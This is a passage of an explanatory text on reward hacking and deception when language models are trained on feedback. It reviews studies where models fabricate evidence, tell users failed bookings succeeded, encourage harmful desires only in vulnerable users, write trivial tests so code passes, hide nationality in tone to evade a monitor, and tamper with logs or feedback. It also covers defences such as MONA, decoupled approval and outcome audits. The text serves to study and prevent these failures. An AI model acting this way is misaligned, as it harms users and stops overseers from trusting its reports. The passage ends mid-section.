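In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, election messages from candidate biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 real examples. The model wrote two messages for each example, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the message the majority chose, and the other also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

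The researchers then tested the models on another 1,024 items per task. To measure deception, they gave GPT-4o the original text and the model's message, and asked whether the message misrepresented a product or spread disinformation. The table shows the results for the second training method. A model that was no better than its untrained version would win 50% of comparisons.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
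|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. The audience saw only the messages, so a false detail could make a message more attractive without risk of detection.

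El and Zou give more dramatic figures in the abstract of their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. A 6.3% increase in sales accompanies a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share accompanies 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement accompanies 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above a 50% win rate, and no actual purchases or votes took place. The increases in deception and disinformation are relative, so the 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% of messages. The sales and election pairs also combine results from different models or training methods, while the social media pair comes from a single trained model.

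The deception scores are uncertain as well. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand, including some on populism and harmful encouragement, and agreed with 88. That is reasonable accuracy, but most of the deception rates are so low that even rare errors could distort them. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest sales pitches, those errors alone would account for Qwen's original deception rate of 0.9%.

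A second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, gave mixed results. Averaged over both models and training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0%, but election disinformation didn't change, even though the models won at least as many comparisons as before. Models can therefore win over an audience without becoming more deceptive, and whether training makes them more deceptive depends on what the audience rewards.

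The researchers also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result. The test doesn't show whether false claims caused this preference, or how buyers would feel when the product arrived.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which false claims are easier to count. It used records of 1,221 criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and could use only a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence it cited was fabricated. A larger model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the increase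 in this probability.

The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor faced a sceptical juror who started at a probability of 10%. It raised that probability by 49 points on average before training and by 86 points afterwards. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and it also fabricated more in two settings it had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Logical arguments also tended to go with larger changes in the juror's view, so the prosecutor had honest ways to earn its reward, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar pattern in competitive games. Agents optimised only for winning gradually became more deceptive. Honest strategies could also win, but they were harder to transfer from one game to another.

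Not all of the prosecutor's false claims were deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, the answer was sometimes yes, and more often after training than before. A developer who looks only for signs of intent to deceive would miss these cases.

### Learning which users to manipulate

The same tricks could work on all the audiences in these experiments. A deployed assistant deals with individuals, and often knows something about each of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only some users give positive feedback to harmful answers, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

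Researchers trained Llama-3-8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings. In one, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model had already had ordinary safety training and almost always behaved well at first, but it learned the harmful answers within a few rounds.

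Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful desires, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This happened even when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible.

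This makes sense from the reward alone. In an invented example, a harmful answer earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, and a good answer earns the reverse. Among 1,000 users, 20 of them vulnerable, the average rewards are:

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Good answers for everyone | 0.96 |
| Harmful answers for everyone | −0.96 |
| Harmful answers for vulnerable users only | 1.00 |

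The last policy scores only slightly higher than the first, so its average rating would hardly attract attention. A random check of 100 conversations would include two vulnerable users on average, and about 13% of such checks would include none.

Standard tests didn't expose the problem either. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity matched the original model's. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, so it could have given a developer false confidence.

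Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They argue that the 2% result matters if a small minority of real users give similar ratings. The same harmful behaviours appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues have since confirmed, with newer models, that training on another party's reactions can increase deception. However, their juror was always the same model, so they did not test whether the prosecutor would target a vulnerable minority.

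### Changing who the users are or what they want

A system can also make its task easier by changing the people it serves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become more predictable. Inflammatory articles might make users more predictable by driving away moderate readers or changing what the remaining readers want to see.

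Suppose the recommender predicts correctly 90% of the time for readers with strong views and 60% of the time for moderates:

| | Readers with strong views | Moderates | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 500 | 500 | 75% |
| After 300 moderates leave | 500 | 200 | 81% |
| After 200 moderates adopt strong views instead | 700 | 300 | 81% |

In both cases accuracy rises by six points, though the recommender is no better at predicting either kind of reader. Counting the readers would reveal the first change but not the second, which leaves the total at 1,000. The new partisans may also sincerely say they like what they read.

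Krueger and colleagues call such changes *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that a system changes the data it will later receive. This can be desirable. A collision warning is meant to make the driver brake and so prevent the collision it predicts. But the recommender's designers wanted it to predict its readers' interests without altering them.

The researchers found that rewarding each action only for its immediate result can fail as a safeguard when another process selects among several learners. Under such a reward, a recommender gains nothing now from having more predictable readers next month. But the researchers used *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to make its readers more predictable will score better by the next selection, so its behavior spreads even though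 its reward never covered the future.

They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent something now but helps it in the next round, so an agent trained only on its present reward should not cooperate. Agents trained with simple learning algorithms didn't, but those trained with population-based training often learned to. In a simulated news service, population-based training made readers' interests change sooner, faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations affect readers, it doesn't show how large this effect is on a real platform.

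The support company could make this mistake with an ordinary algorithm. It might train each version of its assistant on immediate reactions and keep the highest-scoring version at the end of each month. A version that drove away customers whose faults were difficult to fix would have an advantage.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would inherit its changes. This *context swapping* worked in the simple games but not in the simulated news service. A company that uses context swapping should therefore also track who its users are and how their requests change.

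### Tampering with the measurement

Having an instrument report the outcome prevents persuasion but not tampering. The support company could use an error log to check whether the software crashed, but an assistant with permission to change the customer's settings could turn the log off. The company would then record a lasting fix because the log showed no crashes, even though they continued.

Williams and colleagues relate manipulation of users to earlier research on feedback tampering (Everitt and colleagues, 2021) and measurement tampering (Roger and colleagues, 2023). Both kinds of tampering are hard to detect from the measurements alone. If an empty error log usually means that the software works, an empty log from a disabled recorder looks like another success. Detecting tampering requires information about how the result was produced, such as a record of the assistant's commands. It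 also requires examples where someone knows the true outcome, which are scarce when outcomes are hard to observe.

### Protecting the reports

Using several measurements helps if the system can't influence them together. Suppose a log, a survey and a phone call each wrongly show a broken product as fixed 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only one case in 1,000. But if the AI assistant convinces a customer that daily crashes are normal, the customer will give the wrong answer both in the survey and on the phone. Only the log can then reveal the fault, so the chance that all three are wrong rises to 10%. The company would do better to have a technician inspect some of the products than to add another survey, which the customer would also answer wrongly.

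The assistant has also never spoken to the technician. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who will rate its answers, so it can use only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users are easier to target because they reveal their circumstances in the conversation. Outside raters can still make mistakes, as did the students who accepted faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They are also of little use for outcomes that only the user can report, such as whether a headache went away.

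Another defence is to limit how the system can influence the people and instruments that supply its reward. The support company can keep its outcome records in a database that the assistant can't edit, and stop the assistant from asking for good ratings or mentioning the follow-up call. It can also withhold customers' personal details when the assistant doesn't need them, but this makes the assistant less helpful to people whose details are relevant, and customers still reveal a lot in the messages it has to read. Strict separation protects against direct tampering, but Byrnes expects it to fail eventually. He thinks that even keeping the reward button's codes in an underground bunker with no network connection would only delay a sufficiently capable system.

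Developers can also have another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. When Williams and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, it often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't reliably prevent it. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant then learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This still avoided the bad rating that followed an admitted error and was harder for the filter to recognise.

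### Penalising deception separately

A filter leaves the reward for the remaining conversations unchanged. Wei and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty for dishonest or coercive methods. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward became

> increase in the juror's probability − 0.3 × number of kinds of misconduct.

A separate judgement of each trial determined whether the prosecutor had used any of 11 kinds of misconduct, including fabrication, misrepresentation and threats. If a fabricated witness raised the juror's probability by 20 points, the prosecutor gained 0.2 but lost 0.3 as a penalty, for a net change of −0.1. A fabrication that raised the probability by 40 points would still increase the reward by 0.1.

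The penalty also has to survive missed detections. If the judge notices a kind of misconduct only half the time, the average penalty is 0.15, and the 20-point fabrication pays again. More generally, deception pays when

> gain from deception > probability of detection × penalty.

After 200 training steps, the penalty had reduced the number of kinds of misconduct per trial by 56.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 55.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The prosecutors also ended up less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. Their effect on the juror grew by 27.3% and 26.0% respectively during training, whereas the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor's effect grew by about 75% without the penalty.

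Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercion, and false or distorted evidence was harder to reduce. The formula may be partly responsible, because it counts each kind of misconduct only once per trial. A prosecutor who has invented one witness can invent five more without increasing the penalty. Penalising each fabricated claim would remove this loophole, but a judge would then have to count the claims accurately.

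The same model also played the juror, judged misconduct for the penalty, and judged it again to measure misconduct afterwards. Some of the reported improvement could therefore come from misconduct that this model no longer detects. A different judge, or people checking the claims against the evidence list, would test the improvement better.

Two alternatives did worse. Telling the prosecutor which methods were acceptable reduced misconduct at first, but most of the benefit disappeared during training on the juror's reactions. Wei and colleagues also trained the models to identify fabricated evidence. The models became almost perfect at this but still used about as many kinds of misconduct as before. Being able to recognise a false claim doesn't discourage a model from making it when the reward still favours doing so. The best results came from combining written guidance, a small set of honest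 examples from a stronger model, and the penalty.

A developer should keep separate scores for how a system persuades people and how much it changes their views. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model used manipulative methods and, separately, how people's beliefs and decisions changed. A low score for changing minds could mean that the model was honest, or that it tried to manipulate people and failed. In the second case, a more persuasive successor might succeed. The support company could similarly check the assistant's statements against the technical record, even when the customer is satisfied and the fault has not returned.

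## Rewarding approved actions instead of results

The support company could stop rewarding results. An engineer would instead rate each of the assistant's actions by how much they expect it to help, without waiting to see whether the fault returns, and the assistant would learn to take actions that the engineer rates highly. Such a rating is *approval*, and whoever gives it is the *overseer*. Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement applies here, since the assistant can't discover repairs that the engineer underestimates. Supporters of approval accept this limit because it also keeps the assistant from learning tricks that the engineer wouldn't understand.

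### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun's *The spectrum* (2022), part of Ought's essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", describes two reasons to trust a piece of work. One is that similar work has turned out well before, and the other is that each part of the work is the right thing to do. Engineers relied on the second reason when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work. Nobody had launched one before, but they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Training a system on this second kind of judgement is called *process supervision*.

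Process supervision requires splitting a long task into steps that someone can judge separately. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system might search for studies, check that each one tested similar people, check that it was a randomised trial, and combine the results of those that pass. An overseer can rate each step without knowing whether the supplements helped.

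Stuhlmüller and Byun give two main arguments for rewarding approved actions instead of outcomes. Some outcomes, such as the effects of a policy over several decades, arrive too late to train on. A system also can't game an outcome measure that plays no part in its reward. But the overseer's rating is a metric too, so the second argument works only if that rating is harder to game than the outcome measure.

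They also expect developers to find outcome training tempting, because training a whole system on a single metric can almost always improve that metric. Such training replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. One compromise is a business adviser that considers only decisions a human supervisor thinks are good, then uses a forecast of long-term results to choose among those the supervisor rates about equally.

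Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His *Abstract approval-direction* (2015) describes an agent that picks the action its human operator would rate highest after reflection. The alternative is to write a utility function that scores results and build an agent to maximise it. If that function contains a mistake, the agent may pursue the wrong result by means the operator would hate. In an approval-directed agent, the operator's objection to those means directly lowers the action's score.

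The words "after reflection" matter because people who judge in a hurry, like the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, can approve of wrong answers.

Process supervision has had some success in mathematics, where an overseer can check each line of a solution. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on ratings of each step was more reliable than one trained on final answers, but that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. Rating each step doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself. If reinforcement learning adds up the ratings, an early step can still earn credit for making a later one easier to fake.

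### How MONA assigns credit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), a method that changes which rewards an action gets credit for. It targets *multi-step reward hacks*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward.

Ordinary RL credits an action with everything that follows it. At step t, it looks for the action with the highest average value of

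> r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …,

where s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, and γ gives later rewards less weight. MONA instead looks for the action with the highest value of

> r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ).

Here A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic because it ignores later rewards, but it uses non-myopic approval from an overseer who thinks ahead.

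Suppose the support assistant handles a crashing program in two steps. First it prepares, either by collecting crash reports or by turning off the crash log. Then it attempts a repair, and earns 1 if the log shows no further crashes. The engineer gives the first option an approval of 0.3. The second gets only 0.1, because the engineer can't see how it would help. A repair based on the crash reports works 70% of the time, while a disabled log never shows a crash. With γ = 1, the first step gets this credit:

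| First step | Approval | Average reward for the second step | Credit under ordinary RL | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crash reports | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Turn off the log | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Although both use the engineer's ratings, ordinary RL favours turning off the log, while MONA favours collecting crash reports. The engineer only had to prefer the step that made more sense, without having to recognise the hack.

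But if the assistant convinced the engineer that turning off the log would free up memory and stop the crashes, the engineer might give that action an approval of 0.5. MONA would then reinforce the hack. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now. MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits within one step, such as a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

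The developer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. A step of several thousand lines of code can contain an entire hack. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the overseer has to rate more of them.

### Tests in three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three artificial environments. Both methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in how they assigned credit.

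In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the ten tests it passed.

After about 500 training steps, ordinary RL had taught the model to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less reward than ordinary RL, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it could already solve such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn. They believe this instruction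 subtly affected the training.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

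> 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The model trained with ordinary RL exceeded this limit. It learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply, which shows that nationality had been driving its decisions. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The only reward it gave up was reward the designers didn't want it to earn.

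This is weaker evidence that models learn to evade a monitor. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model trained with ordinary RL still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the box go in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, for twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated how often this happened from the original experiment's published data:

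| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked the reward | Did what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in this test came from an ideal strategy that the researchers had calculated in advance, so it was more accurate than most overseers could provide. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed credit from some later steps to do well, but with credit from too many it went back to blocking the camera. In another test, they started with an agent that already hacked the reward every time, and training it with MONA removed the hack.

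In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to collude, but it didn't, so they couldn't test whether MONA would prevent collusion.

Heath also replaced the ideal approval with predictions from simple models trained on examples of the game. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to hack the reward either. Approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus that of hacking, so training the models required examples of the hack, whereas MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to recognise it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval would be safe with full training.

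### What MONA costs

A system trained with MONA can do more than copy its overseer. Suppose A is the average later reward an expert would earn by taking over after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent perfectly maximising r + A at every step will earn at least as much reward as the expert. The agent can do better than the expert because comparing actions is often easier than thinking of them.

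But the agent won't learn a strategy whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo's surprising move in 2016 initially looked like a mistake to top players, so MONA would probably not have taught it. In Go, the reward exactly matches the goal of winning, so missing that move would have weakened the agent without making it safer. When the reward is unreliable, the same restriction also keeps the agent from learning harmful strategies that the overseer can't recognize as harmful.

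In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for most systems, because people could still detect reward hacks and correct them. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. Agents can now sustain unwanted plans for days, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so the advice may be out of date. But the MONA experiments cover only two-step tasks and small grids, so they provide only weak evidence for using it on such agents.

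### Keeping results out of the approval

A company might try to improve how it approves actions by checking where each one leads. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. After the model rewrote an application, a separate model that was no longer learning made the decision, and the rewriter's approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The hack returned, even though the rewriter got no credit for its own later decisions. The rewriter learned to signal nationality through the application's tone, and the other model responded to that signal.

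Asking a better forecaster can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the signal in the tone and predict a correct decision. The overseer would then approve the rewrite without knowing why it scored well. The support company's forecaster could learn that a disabled log predicts 30 days without a recorded crash. An engineer who simply adopted its forecasts would then approve turning off the log.

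Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for overseers to approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option is for overseers to predict how useful an action will be to the AI system, without seeing what the system does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this option to be the right one in many cases. Simulating the rest of the task gives less protection, and using the real result turns MONA back into ordinary RL.

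### Asking about an action the system didn't take

MONA leaves the approval open to tampering. An assistant that could edit the engineer's rating form would have an immediate reason to do so. The engineer could prevent this by rating every action before the assistant takes it, but the assistant would then have to wait each time. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to avoid the wait.

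In *decoupled approval*, the system picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It takes one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training uses only that rating. The support assistant would draft two replies, send one to the customer, and show the other to the engineer.

Suppose the assistant is equally likely to help the customer, which deserves a rating of 1, or to tamper with the form, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever rating the engineer enters. The average recorded ratings are:

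| | Helping | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the action taken | 1 | 5 |
| Rating of a separately chosen action | 3.5 | 2.5 |

With decoupling, the assistant tampers in half of all cases whichever action it asks about, so both averages rise by 2.5. Helping keeps its lead of 1. More generally, if k is the action the system asks about and c is the amount added by tampering, training moves the parameters by an amount proportional to

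> (approval of k + c) × ∇ log π(k | s).

The average of ∇ log π(k | s) over all possible questions is zero, because their probabilities always add up to 1. Since c doesn't depend on k, its effect also averages to zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could change its feedback by moving them. The results for one task were:

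| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with feedback the agent couldn't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental. Most of the improvement over ordinary RL came from myopic approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

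Unlike decoupled approval, the penalty needed a detector, and it failed because the agent learned to avoid that detector. The detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that had trained against it moved each block a little at a time and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on unusually good approval judgments, which came from a model trained on the task's true rewards. A human overseer would have to judge actions the system never took and imagine their consequences.

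The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering changes every rating equally. Suppose the assistant persuades the engineer that tampering is helpful, which adds 5 to the rating only when the assistant asks about tampering. If it does this half the time, tampering gets an average rating of 2.5 and helping gets 1, so training favours tampering. If it does this 10% of the time, tampering gets 0.5 and training still favours helping. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling may still work when such actions are rare enough, but they didn't prove it. Decoupling offers little protection against an assistant that is already persuasive.

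### Approval and hindsight

Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings can teach an assistant to make false promises, and recommended waiting for real or simulated consequences before rating answers. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this hindsight feedback can encourage multi-step hacks. For future, more capable systems, they consider it safer to use foresight and prevent deception within a single answer by other means. They base this partly on the loan experiment with the separate decision-maker, and did not test Liang and colleagues' method.

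The two methods protect against different failures:

| Failure | Hindsight feedback | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says a television has 8K, and the customer finds out on delivery that it doesn't | Lowers the reward | Rewards the claim if the overseer believes it |
| The assistant turns off the crash log, then attempts a repair that doesn't work | Rewards both steps if the rater relies on the log | Gives the first step no credit for the empty log |
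| The assistant persuades the customer that daily crashes are normal | Rewards the reply if the customer stays persuaded | Rewards the reply if the overseer agrees |

A simulator can help with the second failure. If it doesn't include the crash log, turning off the log can't improve the simulated result. But a simulator detailed enough to predict the effects of most repairs may also include the log.

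Approval works better when the overseer can check what the assistant tells the customer. An overseer with the product list would have caught the false claim about the television, and an engineer with access to the customer's settings could check whether the assistant had fixed anything. Farquhar and colleagues suggest combining MONA with *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge well unaided. As these methods improve, approval depends less on how convincing an answer sounds.

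The company can also use outcomes to check its overseers. If the engineers approve of restarts but half of the restarted programs crash again within a week, their approval isn't a good reward. However, if the engineers change their standards in response to outcomes, those outcomes can influence the reward again. An engineer who sees that customers with disabled logs have no recorded crashes might start approving of disabling logs. Engineers should therefore learn from cases where someone has checked the result independently, and should understand why an action worked before approving it.

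### Choosing what to reward

Before a company trains an assistant on its overseers' approval, it can test how well they predict results. It could show engineers pairs of old repairs, hide the results, and ask which repair lasted. If they are right only 55% of the time, their approval predicts results hardly better than a coin toss. If the outcomes are also slow to appear or easy to manipulate, neither approval nor outcomes will provide a good reward, and the company should limit what the assistant can do without a person's permission.

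Irreversible actions need particular caution, because a system trained on outcomes learns from a mistake only after someone has suffered from it. A system that suggests code edits can make thousands of mistakes with little harm, since the programmer can reject them. But learning this way is unsafe for a system that deletes customers' data, even if the result is immediate and easy to measure.

If the engineers can predict which repairs will last, approval is the better basis for rewarding the support assistant, because of the 30-day delay and because customers rely on what it tells them. The company would then keep outcomes out of the reward and use them to check whether the approved repairs worked. For forecasts of public events, outcome training is usually better, because the forecaster can't influence the result and experts often predict it badly.

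| Consideration | Favours training on outcomes | Favours training on approval and using outcomes only for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Results arrive soon enough to train the current version | Results arrive after the company has replaced the version that produced them |
| Influence over the report | The system can't affect the person or instrument that reports the result | The system can persuade the person or alter the instrument |
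| Overseers' foresight | Experts often misjudge which actions will work | Experts can usually predict what will work and explain why |
| Reversibility | People can easily undo a bad action | The action causes permanent changes |
| Cost of error | Mistakes are cheap enough to learn from | Even a rare mistake would cause serious harm |

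## Auditing the metric after release

Suppose the support company now rewards its assistant for repairs the engineers approve, but still counts closed tickets to track performance. The company validated that count before release, but the assistant, the software and the customers have changed since then. To find out whether a closed ticket still means a lasting fix, the company can run an *outcome audit*, the random 30-day check whose results stay out of training.

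### Running the audit

The audit has four steps:

1. Each week, a program that the assistant can't influence picks closed tickets at random.
2. Thirty days after each ticket closed, a caller who doesn't know which version handled it asks the customer whether the fault has come back.
3. The caller records the answer in a database that the training team can't read.
4. Each quarter, the company compares the audit results with the closed-ticket count.

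The program should pick tickets only after they close, so that neither the assistant nor a manager can treat the chosen customers better. The caller should ask the same question every quarter, because rewording it can change the answers even if the repairs stay the same. The conversations can still go into the training data as long as the call results are left out.

With invented figures, and assuming again that every lasting fix belongs to a closed ticket, a year of audits might look like this:

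| Quarter | Closed, per 1,000 tickets | Share of closed tickets that stayed fixed | Lasting fixes, per 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| 2 | 660 | 85% | 561 |
| 3 | 720 | 75% | 540 |
| 4 | 800 | 60% | 480 |

In the second quarter, the closed-ticket count became a worse guide, but customers got more lasting fixes. By the fourth quarter, they were getting fewer lasting fixes. The company therefore needs both of the last two columns, because the share alone would have wrongly suggested in the second quarter that the assistant was getting worse, and the closed-ticket count alone would never have shown the later decline.

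### How many tickets to follow up

The sample size depends mainly on how small a change the company wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of closed tickets that stay fixed in two periods, the number of followed-up tickets needed in each period is about

> (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so when nothing has changed, the company gets a false alarm in one comparison in 20. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, known as its power. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 tickets.

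| Share falls from 90% to | Followed-up tickets needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 30 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 680 |
| 88% | about 3,800 |

At ten minutes a call, 680 calls take about 113 hours a quarter. A company that can't spare that much time can still detect a collapse like version B's with very few calls.

If the company repeats the test over eight independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%, so it should confirm an alarm with a second sample before it withdraws a version. It should also compare each quarter with both the first quarter and the previous one. A share that falls by one point a quarter will rarely trigger an alarm from one quarter to the next, but after five quarters it will have fallen from 90% to 85%.

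### Customers who don't answer

The 680 tickets are ones where the company learns the result. If only 60% of customers answer, it has to call about 1,130. A larger sample doesn't help, though, if the customers who answer differ from those who don't. In this example, customers whose fault has returned become less willing to talk to the company:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closed tickets sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
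| Still fixed after 30 days | 900 | 850 |
| Customers with a lasting fix who answer | 540 (60%) | 510 (60%) |
| Customers with a returned fault who answer | 60 (60%) | 57 (38%) |
| Share fixed among those who answer | 90% | 90% |

The audit does not show the fall. The overall response rate gives little warning, since it drops only from 60% to 57%. Making more calls of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove its bias.

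The company can calculate how wrong the result could be. In the second period, 433 customers didn't answer. If all their faults had returned, the true share of lasting fixes would be 51%, and if none had, it would be 94%. To narrow this range, the company could pick 100 of the 433 at random and try much harder to reach them, for example by paying them to answer, whether or not the fix lasted. About 79 of them would report a lasting fix. Applying that rate to all 433 gives an estimated share of (510 + 0.79 × 433) / 1,000, or 85%.

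### Signs of gaming

An audit can show that closed tickets have become a less reliable metric without showing why. Three patterns suggest gaming, but each also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Closures rise but lasting fixes don't | The assistant closes tickets without repairing anything | Harder faults, or an audit too small to detect a real improvement |
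| A type of action vanishes or multiplies | Training has found that the action affects the score | A software update that makes the action more or less useful |
| The gains come from cases nobody checks | The assistant takes shortcuts where they go unpunished | Simpler faults in those cases |

The company can detect the second sign soonest, because it can count actions without waiting 30 days. Cursor noticed Composer's needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code. But this monitoring covers only the actions that somebody thought to count.

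To look for the third sign, the company could split customers by whether they share crash reports. Suppose closures rise by 2% among those who do and by 15% among those who don't. The company could then ask a random sample of the second group to let a technician inspect their software. If the repairs are as good in the second group as in the first, the company can rule out the shortcut.

These signs don't show whether the assistant intended to cheat. An assistant can also be dishonest without showing any of them. For example, if it convinces customers that daily crashes are normal, closures and audit results will rise together.

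### Keeping some customers on an older version

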